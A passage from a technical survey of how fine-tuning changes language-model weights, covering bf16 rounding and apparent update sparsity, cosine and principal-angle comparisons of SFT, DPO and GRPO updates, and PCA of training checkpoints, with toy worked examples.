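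The "chance" baseline here assumes that every weight in the matrix is equally likely to change. That can't be true in bf16, because a small weight needs a much smaller update to change than a large one does. Suppose half of the weights are small and change with probability 60%, and the other half are large and change with probability 10%. Each run then changes 35% of the weights, so the usual baseline predicts an overlap of 35%. But two independent runs would overlap by (0.5·0.36 + 0.5·0.01) / 0.35, or about 53%.

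So part of the overlap, perhaps a large part, may come only from the sizes of the weights. The stripes may too, since a matrix row with unusually small entries will show up in every run. A map of the starting weights' sizes, drawn next to the consensus map, would show how much of the pattern they account for.

### Away from the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues propose a different explanation, the Three-Gate Theory. First, a model that learns from its own answers changes its output probabilities only slightly at each step, which limits how far the weights can move. Second, the structure pretraining left in the weights steers the movement away from each weight matrix's strongest directions. Third, bf16 rounding hides the smallest movements, so a bias in where the weights move looks like sparsity.

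By the mathematics for the first gate, a step with a KL divergence of at most K has a norm of at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is a lower limit on how strongly the model's outputs change with movement along the directions that the update uses. The bound is only useful if μ isn't close to zero. As the rescaling example in the previous section showed, AdamW can move weights in directions that don't affect the outputs at all, and along those μ would be zero.

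For the second gate, they split each pretrained matrix into its SVD pieces, kept the strongest k, and added these back together. The weights with the largest entries in this reconstruction are the **principal weights**. For the toy matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the strongest piece alone has rows (1.00, 1.62) and (1.62, 2.62). If one weight in four counts as principal, it is the 3, because the largest entry, 2.62, is in its position.

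In real models, the weights that RLVR changed included fewer principal weights and more of the smallest weights than a random selection would have. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights dropped further. They take this as evidence that RLVR avoids the principal directions. But rounding would produce the same result, because principal weights are often large, like the 3 in the toy matrix, and large weights are the hardest to change in bf16. Removing the small ones leaves a set that is even harder to change. A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

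They also found that RLVR left the matrices' singular values almost unchanged and rotated the strongest singular directions very little, while SFT shifted both more. The toy update, with a relative norm of 8%, moves the singular values from 3.62 and 1.38 to 3.55 and 1.46 and rotates the strongest output direction by about 6 degrees. An update with a smaller norm would change both less. According to a theorem that Zhu and colleagues use, the sine of the rotation angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between the matrix's own singular values. The contrast with SFT may therefore reflect the norms of the updates, and a random update of the same norm would be the natural comparison.

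This part of the study includes two preference-trained models, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO. Their singular values and directions were about as stable as after RLVR, and the changed weights again tended to avoid the principal ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the pattern is not limited to mathematics and automatic checks.

Training experiments gave some further support. Training all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps gave an average of 58.6% on four mathematics tests. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 55.4%, and training only the other half gave 56.9%. Training a random 74% of the weights also gave 56.9%, while training a selection of the same size that favoured small and non-principal weights gave 58.4%. The differences are modest, and rounding may also have slowed the training of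 the principal weights.

### The rotation test

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern by scrambling that structure without changing what the model computes. Rotating the value vector that W_v produces in an attention head, and rotating W_o to match, leaves the result the same. For example, if W_v produces (1, 0) and W_o multiplies it by (2, 3), the result is 1·2 + 0·3 = 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 3.54), and their dot product is still 2.

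They did this in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base and also changed the order of the attention heads in layer 20. Then they trained the scrambled model and compared its changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the level of chance in the two scrambled layers and stayed high in all the others.

The result shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged in the matrix, not just on which grid positions the optimiser favours. It doesn't show that the strongest directions steer the updates, because Zhu and colleagues would have seen the same loss of overlap if small weights changed most easily. Rotation scrambles which weights are small. In the example, it turned a weight of 0 into 0.71 and a weight of 2 into −0.71. Reordering the heads also scrambles them, since the weight at a given position now belongs to a different head.

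### Rounding one step at a time

Engineers have a practical reason to count changed weights. In reinforcement learning, one group of machines trains the model while another uses it to generate answers, and the second group needs the new weights after every step. If few stored values change, the training machines only have to send those. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1 to 3% of the entries changed per step, scattered over almost every matrix. On Qwen3-8B, the share was 0.96% with GRPO and 0.93% with RLOO.

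Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, traced the cause of this sparsity. They ran GRPO on five models with up to 7 billion weights and compared the weights' bf16 values bit by bit after each step. About 99% of the values were unchanged, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero.

Their explanation starts with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Adam's rescaling makes nearly every weight move by about the learning rate, here 0.000003, whatever the size of its gradient. A step changes a bf16 value only if it is at least roughly 1/256 of the weight, so a step of 0.000003 immediately changes only weights smaller than about 256 × 0.000003, or 0.00077. In the five models, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than that, and the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018.

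Steps too small to change a weight's bf16 value are lost if the software keeps the weights only in bf16. Most systems also keep a master copy in float32, a format with 23 bits for the digits. Values near 0.02 are only 0.000000002 apart in float32, so the small steps add up. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. Even with a master copy, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes updates that are nearly dense in float32 and about 99% sparse in bf16.

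Even if 99% of weights are unchanged at each step, a much smaller share can be unchanged over a whole run, because different weights move to the next representable value at different times. Any comparison of the two figures should include the number of steps.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) has the most direct test of how the number format affects sparsity. They found sparse updates when they trained in bf16, but the sparsity disappeared when they repeated the training entirely in float32, and the model performed identically. The updates had full rank for every algorithm they tried, including SFT.

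This also weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. It explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the norm, whereas the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96%.

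### The training or the number format?

The disagreement is about what remains after allowing for rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers that already had high probability under the model. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They ruled out the KL penalty and gradient clipping as main causes because sparsity was 69.8% in a GRPO run with both and 68.8% in a run with neither.

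Most of their other comparisons use published models, which differ in more than their data, most obviously in learning rate. Developers usually choose a lower rate for reinforcement learning than for SFT, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in an RLVR run, most of the sparsity disappeared.

They nevertheless argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because their software accumulates updates in float32, so small steps should eventually add up and change the stored weights. But steps only add up if they point the same way. If a weight is stored as 0.02 and its master copy moves 300 times by 0.000001, up or down at random, the copy will typically end up 0.000017 from where it started. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 such weights will move the 0.000061 needed to change the stored value. After 3,000 steps,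 about 27% of the stored values will have changed. With a learning rate ten times as high, 300 steps are enough to change about 72%.

Real gradients are not random, so this null model is too simple to predict the sparsity of an actual run. But it reproduces three observations without favouring any particular weights: the high sparsity of short runs, the slow decline with longer training, and the contrast between low and high learning rates. Those observations alone are therefore not enough to show that a special subnetwork exists.

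The optimiser also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee and colleagues used plain gradient descent (SGD) for reinforcement learning. It matched or outperformed AdamW while changing less than 0.02% of the weights, over 1,000 times fewer than AdamW changed. SGD barely moves a weight with a small gradient, whereas AdamW gives it a step of nearly the usual size. Many of AdamW's changes may therefore be unnecessary for the result.

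Some evidence for concentrated learning doesn't rely on counting bf16 changes. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own answers are to each weight before any training. For weight i, this diagonal Fisher information is

```
F_i  =  average of ( ∂ log π_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i )²      over answers y that the model writes itself

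|g_i|  ≤  s · √F_i
```

The second line limits the weight's average gradient g_i. In reinforcement learning, s measures how much the rewards for one prompt vary. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of 50%, s is 0.5, so a weight with F_i = 0.0001 has an average gradient of at most 0.005. A weight with low sensitivity therefore has a small average gradient, whatever behavior is being rewarded.

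In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random choice. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the high-Fisher weights on mathematics. Training 0.1% of the weights, about 1.7 million, produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did clearly worse.

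This experiment is stronger than the earlier subnetwork test because choosing the weights didn't require a finished training run. It shows that a small set of weights can produce most of the effect of training, but not that only this set can, or that these weights change most in ordinary training. The bound concerns gradients at a single step, and AdamW largely evens out differences in gradient size. The experiments cover reinforcement learning and distillation from a teacher model, but not DPO.

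Repeating Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 test on a DPO run would help, provided that it measures more than the number of unchanged weights. In float32, a weight that has moved by a hundred-millionth counts as changed, so almost any training looks dense. If one weight moves by 1 and 99 others move by 0.001, the sparsity is zero, but the one weight accounts for 99.99% of the squared norm. The share of the squared norm in the largest 1% of changes would show this concentration in either format.

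Relative norms need the float32 copy too. If every weight in a matrix is 0.01 and training moves each by 0.00001, the update's relative norm is 0.1%, but subtracting the two bf16 files gives exactly zero.

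## Comparing the directions of two updates

Two training runs that start from the same weights can change a model by the same amount but in completely different directions. The simplest way to compare their updates is the **global cosine**, which is computed over all the matrices at once, so matrices that changed a lot dominate the result. For example, if one layer's update is (10, 0) in both runs, and a second layer's is (1, 0) in one run and (0, 1) in the other, the global cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the second layer's two updates are at right angles. Computing a separate cosine for each layer shows this difference.

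Computing the cosine between two checkpoints' complete weights before subtracting them is a useful check that one model descends from the other. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a cosine of 0.00 between the published SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and the main release of its base model. A checkpoint on another branch had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model, so Altaf used it as the starting point.

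**Principal angles** compare subspaces instead of single directions. For each update to a matrix, one takes the k strongest output directions from its SVD. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. To compute them, one puts the two sets of directions into the columns of matrices S and T. The singular values of SᵀT are the cosines of the angles, as in the definition that *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* (2026) uses. Here are three updates to a matrix with two inputs and three outputs:

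```
      A                B                C
|  2    0  |     |  2    0   |    |  0     2  |
|  0    1  |     |  0    0.6 |    |  0.6   0  |
|  0    0  |     |  0    0.8 |    |  0.8   0  |

output directions of A:          (1, 0, 0)  and  (0, 1, 0)
output directions of B and C:    (1, 0, 0)  and  (0, 0.6, 0.8)

SᵀT  =  | 1   0   |       principal angles 0° and 53°
        | 0   0.6 |

cosine of A and B  =  (2·2 + 1·0.6) / (√5 · √5)  =  0.92
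cosine of A and C  =  0
```

C has the same output directions as B but pairs each with the other input. Its cosine with A is therefore zero, but its principal angles with A are the same as B's. Reversing every sign in B would change its cosine with A to −0.92 but leave the angles unchanged, so principal angles can't distinguish an update from its opposite.

### What chance produces

If we rotate an n-dimensional space so that one direction lies along an axis, its cosine with a second, unrelated direction is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. The coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n.

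| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Typical distance from a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.57° |
| 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.02° |
| 7 billion | 0.000012 | 0.0007° |

When the number of dimensions is large, the angle between two random directions follows a bell curve around 90 degrees. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result to the mathematician Émile Borel. The probability that the angle differs from 90 degrees by more than any fixed amount falls exponentially as dimensions are added, according to *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013).

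Two unrelated updates to a language model will therefore be almost exactly at right angles. In a model with 7 billion weights, random directions typically have cosines of about 0.00001 in size. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports cosines of about this size between reinforcement learning updates for different tasks, and gives this as a reason why the tasks interfere so little, but cosines this small need no explanation. The paper's SFT updates are more surprising because their cosines are between 0.1 and 1.

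A small cosine can also be well above chance. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compared GRPO with evolution strategies and measured cosines of about 0.0001 between the two methods' updates. The paper calls the updates almost orthogonal, but two random updates to 3 to 4 billion weights would typically have a cosine of only about 0.00002.

However, two updates can easily have a higher cosine than this null model predicts. Otherwise unrelated updates that stay within the same 10,000 directions have a typical cosine of 0.01, and any two runs on similar text are likely to share some directions. A cosine above 1/√n shows that two updates have something in common, which may just be the data or the model's architecture.

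Principal angles need their own null model. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a space with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the smallest angle is typically 80 to 85 degrees and the largest is 89.7 to 89.8 degrees. A largest angle close to 90 degrees is therefore uninformative, but a smallest angle of 55 degrees is far below what chance would typically produce.

### Six losses on the same answers

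*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of DPO with other training methods. The researchers used about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions with six different losses. Every run used the same random seed and applied rank-32 LoRA to the four attention matrices in all 36 layers. Each run lasted 1,500 steps, but the researchers made the comparisons at step 1,000. They later added GRPO in its usual online form, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training.

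| Method | What it learns from | Cosine with SFT | Smallest principal angle with SFT (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All solutions, right or wrong | 1 | 0° |
| RFT | Only the correct solutions | 0.977 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | All solutions, weighted by reward | 0.967 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | All solutions, weighted by reward relative to the group | about 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DFT | All solutions, each token weighted by its current probability | 0.572 | 26.7° |
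| DPO | Pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution | about 0.06 | 54.6° |
| Online GRPO | The model's own new answers | 0.025 | not given |

SFT, RFT and RIFT made practically the same update. Leaving out the wrong solutions, or giving them less weight, changed the update's length by a few percent and barely changed its direction. DFT, which changes one line of the SFT code and doesn't use the rewards, changed the direction much more.

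Nikolich and colleagues also report that 67% of the offline GRPO update is orthogonal to SFT. This follows from the cosine of 0.74, since √(1 − 0.74²) is 0.67. Measured by squared norm, so that the parallel and orthogonal shares add up to 100%, the orthogonal share is 45%.

DPO is the outlier on every measure. Its update is about one-thirteenth as long as SFT's. Its effective rank (a smooth count of the directions an update uses) is 24.5 out of a possible 32, compared with about 16 for SFT. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that DPO's update occupies a nearly orthogonal subspace.

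DPO's update is mostly different from SFT's, but the two share a small part. All six runs started with the same random LoRA matrix A. If A barely moves, the updates can differ freely only in B, which has about ten million entries. Chance would then give a cosine of about 0.0003, so the measured cosine of 0.06 is about 190 standard deviations above chance. The smallest principal angle, 54.6 degrees, is also far below the 80 degrees or more between random subspaces. The largest of the ten angles is between 89.6 and 89.8 degrees in the middle half of the matrices. The paper takes this to mean that the subspaces are orthogonal throughout, but random subspaces give the same figure.

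### The barrier and the accuracy

Nikolich and colleagues also report a loss barrier between RIFT and DPO, meaning that loss rises along the straight line between the two models. They print three losses from this line, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. The last is the DPO model's own loss, so these values show no peak between the two models. The loss also rises between SFT and offline GRPO, from 2.06 to 4.93, but they conclude that those two models share a basin.

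The loss is a poor guide to accuracy in this case. The DPO model had both the highest loss and the highest accuracy of the models compared. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to the correct final answer immediately after the question, before any reasoning. A model that usually reasons at length will assign a low probability to an immediate answer, even if it is good at mathematics. On competition problems, the DPO model's correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT.

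The accuracy figures need a comparison too. Nikolich and colleagues describe DPO in their conference summary as "a genuinely different algorithm" and the only one that is meaningfully more accurate. Here are the paper's results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and AIME26, a competition with 30:

| Model | GSM8K | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% | 6.7% |
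| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| DPO, in the table with the untrained model | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO, in the abstract | 93.5% | 30.0% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |

The two DPO results for AIME26 correspond to four and nine correct answers, compared with five before training. On GSM8K, DPO left accuracy unchanged, while SFT lowered it by more than six points. DPO therefore did better than SFT mostly because it did not make the model worse, as we would expect if its short update had barely changed the model.

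The same may be true of the activations. In the last third of the network, the DPO model's hidden states had a similarity of only about 0.45 to those of the offline GRPO and DFT models, where 1 means the same geometry. But this compares the trained models with one another, not with the original model, so the other two may be the ones that moved away from it.

### Learning rates, data and random seeds

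DPO's run differed from the others in learning rate and amount of data as well as in loss. Its learning rate was a tenth of theirs, because higher rates made it unstable, and it had about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 solutions for the other methods. In 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, DPO went through its data about 18 times, while SFT used less than half of its own.

Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT at several learning rates. A tenfold change in the rate made the update about three times as long and changed its direction, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the two versions. The learning rate therefore probably accounts for part of DPO's difference from SFT, but its effect would have to be much stronger on DPO than on SFT to explain a cosine of 0.06 or an update one-thirteenth as long. The loss and the data must also matter, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

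Changing the random seed had a larger effect. The updates from two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the learning rate used for DPO, and 0.36 at a rate 100 times as high. Yet there was no loss barrier between the two runs, as the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher. Their strongest output directions agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but their strongest input directions hardly agreed (0.07).

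LoRA's random matrix A explains this pattern. B starts at zero, so the first step of gradient descent changes only B. Suppose the loss calls for adding an output u whenever the input is v = (1, 0), and take rank 1:

```
first update   ΔW  =  u · (A·v) · A        (leaving out the learning rate)

seed 1:   A = (1,  1)    →    ΔW = u · (1,  1)
seed 2:   A = (1, −1)    →    ΔW = u · (1, −1)
```

Both updates have the output direction u, and both add exactly u for the input (1, 0). They differ only for inputs with a nonzero second component. But the cosine between the updates is zero, because their input directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles.

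*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) proves a more general version of this for a simplified model of training. Every run's update has a positive component along the direction of steepest descent, so the updates share a common direction on average, although a particular pair may have a cosine of zero or less. The proof doesn't cover AdamW.

The cosine between LoRA updates from different seeds varies widely between set-ups. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), it averaged 0.424 for runs on the same model and task. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which trained models to predict brain activity, it averaged only 0.026, even though the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934 between seeds. A cosine between LoRA updates therefore means little without the cosine between seeds trained with the same loss in the same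 experiment.

Full fine-tuning has no random A matrix, but repeated DPO runs still produce updates that point in different directions. Altaf trained all the weights of a small Qwen model with DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint, using a different seed and a different sample of 10,000 preference pairs each time. The cosine between the two updates was 0.084. A control run used the first run's pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, leaving no net preference to learn. On new pairs, the control model chose the preferred answer 51% of the time, compared with 65% and 74% for the models from the real runs.

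The control had a cosine of 0.040 with the first run, whose pairs it shared, and 0.001 with the second. This suggests that most of the 0.084 comes from the preferences, although Altaf warns against this reading because the two real runs had 16% of their pairs in common and there was only one control. Principal angles did not show the difference, because swapping a pair reverses its training signal and the angles ignore signs. The overlap between the 16 strongest output directions was 0.28 for the two real runs and 0.27 for the first run and its control, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for random subspaces.

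Putting these results side by side shows how little a cosine says by itself. The first four rows are from Nikolich and colleagues, the other two from Altaf:

| What differs between the two runs | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Loss: SFT or RFT | 0.977 |
| Learning rate, tenfold, with SFT | about 0.55 |
| Seed, with SFT | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Loss, learning rate and amount of data: SFT or DPO | about 0.06 |
| Seed and data sample, with DPO | 0.084 |
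| Half the preferences swapped, with DPO | 0.040 |

Online GRPO also used the same seed as SFT, so its cosine of 0.025 with SFT can't come from a different A. Nikolich and colleagues attribute it to the model learning from its own answers. That is plausible, but the run was also shorter, and they give its learning rate as 0.000001 in one place and 0.00001 in another. The update from online DAPO, a similar method to GRPO, was also nearly orthogonal to SFT's. Its cosine with online GRPO's update was −0.16, so learning from its own answers didn't move the model's weights in a common direction across the two runs.

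### Scaled strengths and rotated directions

One can also compare a trained matrix with the original, piece by piece. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, computed the SVD of each matrix before and after training and propose a simple rule:

```
W_before  =  U · Σ · Vᵀ

W_after   ≈  (U·Q) · (α·Σ) · (V·Q)ᵀ
```

Σ holds the strengths, and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. According to the rule, training multiplies all the strengths by one factor α and applies the same rotation Q to the output and input directions. The main study covers instruction tuning and distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An appendix reports the same pattern in three models trained with GRPO or PPO.

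| Starting model | Training | Factor, most matrices | Factor, W_o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruction tuning | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 0.99 | 1.40 |

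He and Cao compare the factor to a temperature. If training multiplies both W_q and W_k by 0.9, every attention score shrinks to 0.81 times its original value, which spreads attention more evenly over the tokens.

He and Cao tested the rule by editing the trained models. Replacing the strengths in the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-weight model with rescaled copies of the original ones changed its GSM8K score only from 85.1% to 85.6%. Undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced the score to zero, and reconstructing that rotation from the other side's brought the score back to 84.5%. They conclude that the shared rotation carries the meaning of what the model learned.

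But a shared rotation is also what almost any small update produces. Take a matrix with two pieces of similar strength and change one arbitrary entry:

```
  before              update             after
| 1.1   0  |    +   | 0   0.1 |    =   | 1.1   0.1 |
|  0   1.0 |        | 0    0  |        |  0    1.0 |

output directions turn by 21°,  input directions turn by 24°
```

The update's norm is only 7% of the matrix's, but it turns both sides a long way, and by nearly the same angle. When two pieces have strengths σ_i and σ_j, and m_ij and m_ji are the update's entries that mix them, small turns follow

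```
output turn − input turn   =   (m_ij − m_ji) / (σ_j + σ_i)
output turn + input turn   =   (m_ij + m_ji) / (σ_j − σ_i)
```

The second denominator is tiny when two pieces have similar strengths, as many neighbouring pieces in a large matrix do. The common turn can then be large while the difference between the sides stays small, whatever the update contains. Undoing the turn on only one side would also change the matrix a lot, so it would probably ruin the model even if the rotation were an accident. He and Cao compare their models with a separately pretrained one, which differs from the original far more than a trained copy does. A random update of the same norm would be a better control, as it would for Zhu and colleagues' measurements of rotation.

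Altaf ran a control of this kind for the strengths. Adding a random update as large as the real one to Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank of its matrices by only 0.5%, but the GSM8K score fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A model can therefore be wrecked while its strengths barely change. The factors close to 1 in the table need no special explanation, but a uniform factor of 0.90, or a factor of 1.4 in W_o alone, does.

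In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) tested how much the rescaling matters. They wrote each update in the original matrix's singular directions, as UᵀΔW·V. The diagonal changes the strengths of existing pieces, and the other entries mix one piece's input with another's output. A third part of the update is whatever doesn't fit in these coordinates. They removed the diagonal part from the updates of 25 trained models that had improved on their base models, mostly in mathematics. In 24 cases the score changed by at most 4.3 points. Usually the diagonal part was so small that removing a random part of the same size did no harm either. In one model with a larger diagonal part, removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2.

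The distilled 1.5-billion-weight model, one of those with the enlarged W_o, was the exception and lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it got stuck reconsidering its answers over and over, and wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. He and Cao had suggested that the larger W_o encourages longer reasoning. Qi and colleagues' result is evidence for the opposite, although the diagonal part covers every matrix, not only W_o.

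### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

Qi and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning continues in the direction that SFT took. For 12 pairs of successive stages, they measured the cosine between the mixing parts of the two updates and compared it with a null model for matrices of the same shapes. Six of the cosines were significantly negative, three were slightly positive, and three were indistinguishable from chance. The negative cosines suggest that reinforcement learning reverses some of what SFT did, but only slightly, since all the cosines are close to zero.

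When SFT and reinforcement learning started separately from the same base model, their updates were much more alike. In one pair with controlled data and compute, they were nearly identical in direction and length. This conflicts with the cosine of 0.025 that Nikolich and colleagues found between SFT and online GRPO. The studies differ in their data and in whether they used LoRA, so the results don't justify a general claim that reinforcement learning updates are at right angles to SFT updates.

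### Input directions and output directions

Some of what updates have in common comes from the way gradients work. When a matrix multiplies an activation a_t for token t, its gradient is a sum over tokens,

```
∇W  =  Σ_t  δ_t · a_tᵀ
```

where δ_t is the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the matrix's output. The input side of the gradient therefore consists entirely of activations. These come from the model and the text, and the loss has no part in them.

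In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured the share of an update's squared norm that lies in the 50 directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They divided this by the share expected by chance, so a random update gives a ratio of 1. Across 14 comparisons of aligned models with their base models, the ratio averaged 2.08 for the query and key matrices. For the matrices that write a block's results back into the token vectors (W_o and the last MLP matrix), they used the 50 directions with the strongest effect on the next-token scores, and the ratio averaged only 1.10. With 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 2 means that only 2.4% of the update's squared norm lies in the 50 directions.

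To test whether preference training was responsible, Ruscio and Thompson trained copies of Pythia-410M for 128 steps each on plain text, with SFT and with DPO. The ratio for the query and key matrices was 6.9 with plain text, 3.5 with SFT and 3.7 with DPO, while the ratio for the output matrices was 1.42 in all three. The query and key ratio was 3.3 even in late pretraining, and they conclude that the pattern occurs in late training of any kind. The DPO runs are weak evidence, though, because they improved the model's preference for the better answer on only 46% to 55% of the test pairs.

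The pattern also depends partly on the optimiser. In the DPO runs, the raw gradient had a ratio of 7.6, and AdamW's rescaling of each weight reduced it to 3.1. Shuffling the pairing of δ_t with activations left the gradient's ratio almost unchanged, at 7.9, which confirms that the ratio comes from the activations and not from what the model was learning about each token.

The choice of starting checkpoint can hide what DPO does. For OLMo 2 7B, the ratio was 1.71 from the base model to the SFT model and 1.70 from the base model to the DPO model, so DPO appeared to change almost nothing. The DPO update alone, measured from the SFT model, had a ratio of 2.67. For Tülu 3 8B, the DPO update alone had a ratio of 2.08, close to the 2.17 of its SFT stage.

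These results fit Nikolich and colleagues' finding that the updates from DPO and the other losses are more alike on the input side than on the output side. With the same seed, the strongest input directions of DPO and the SFT-like methods had an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.70, while their strongest output directions averaged only 0.11. The shared A confines all the input directions to the same 32 dimensions, but that alone would give an average of only about 0.14. With different seeds the pattern reverses, because each run's A limits the update to different input directions. The reversal is an effect of LoRA and wouldn't occur in full fine-tuning.

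Ruscio and Thompson's common pattern is also consistent with the near-zero cosines. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have half their squared length along the first axis, yet they are at right angles. Similarly, SFT and DPO can concentrate on the same inputs to the same degree but change the model's response to them in different ways.

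## Projecting a training run onto a page

A run with 100 saved checkpoints is 100 points in a space with billions of dimensions. But those points span at most 99 dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane. We can therefore compute the exact distances between them, and a full PCA, from a small table with one row and one column per checkpoint.

### The table of inner products

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, as in the calculation of a cosine. To fill the table, one first subtracts the starting weights θ_0 from every checkpoint:

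```
x_t              =  θ_t − θ_0
G(s,t)           =  x_s · x_t
distance²(s,t)   =  G(s,s) + G(t,t) − 2·G(s,t)

centred table    =  G(s,t) − mean of row s − mean of column t + mean of all cells
coordinate of checkpoint t on axis k   =  √λ_k · u_k(t)
share of variation on axis k           =  λ_k / (sum of all λ)
```

The u_k are the eigenvectors of the centred table, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector gives the same list of numbers multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue λ_k. A computer can find the eigenvectors of a 100-by-100 table in a fraction of a second.

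For 100 checkpoints, the table needs 5,050 different products, including each checkpoint's product with itself. Every product is a sum over all the weights, so a program can load the same matrix from all 100 checkpoints, compute its part of each sum, add it to the running totals and move on to the next matrix. This avoids the heavy resource use that *GradVis* warns about. The partial table for each matrix is worth keeping because it gives a PCA of that matrix alone.

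Subtracting the starting weights first also reduces rounding error. Suppose the weights have a norm of 100 and training moves them by 0.1. Their squared norm is 10,000, and near that value float32 numbers are about 0.001 apart. The squared distance is only 0.01, so computing it from the raw weights could give an error of 10% or more.

If even reading the checkpoints is impractical, one can record a random projection of the weights during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reduced the 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 30,000 numbers this way. Such a projection typically changes the squared distance between two checkpoints by less than 1%.

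### A run of four checkpoints

Take the toy matrix from the first section, with weights (2, 1, 1, 3), and suppose that each of three training steps raises a different weight by 0.1. The last checkpoint is then (2.1, 1.1, 1.1, 3). In units of 0.1, the tables are:

```
inner products          centred table
0  0  0  0               0.875   0.125  −0.375  −0.625
0  1  1  1               0.125   0.375  −0.125  −0.375
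0  1  2  2              −0.375  −0.125   0.375   0.125
0  1  2  3              −0.625  −0.375   0.125   0.875
```

One eigenvector of the centred table is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the first row by it gives 0.25, which is half of its first entry, so its eigenvalue is 0.5. The other two eigenvalues above zero are 1.71 and 0.29. The coordinates are:

| Checkpoint | First axis (68%) | Second axis (20%) | Third axis (12%) |
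|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Each of the three steps changed a different weight. But the first two PCA axes, which capture 88% of the variation, show the path as a tidy U, as if the run had set off in one direction and gradually turned. The first axis, (0.5, 0.71, 0.5, 0), is a blend of all three steps that PCA constructed to fit this path.

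The plot also doesn't show how far the points are from the page. Checkpoint 1 is 0.35 units above or below the page, which is the same as its distance from each axis on the page.

### Choosing the axes

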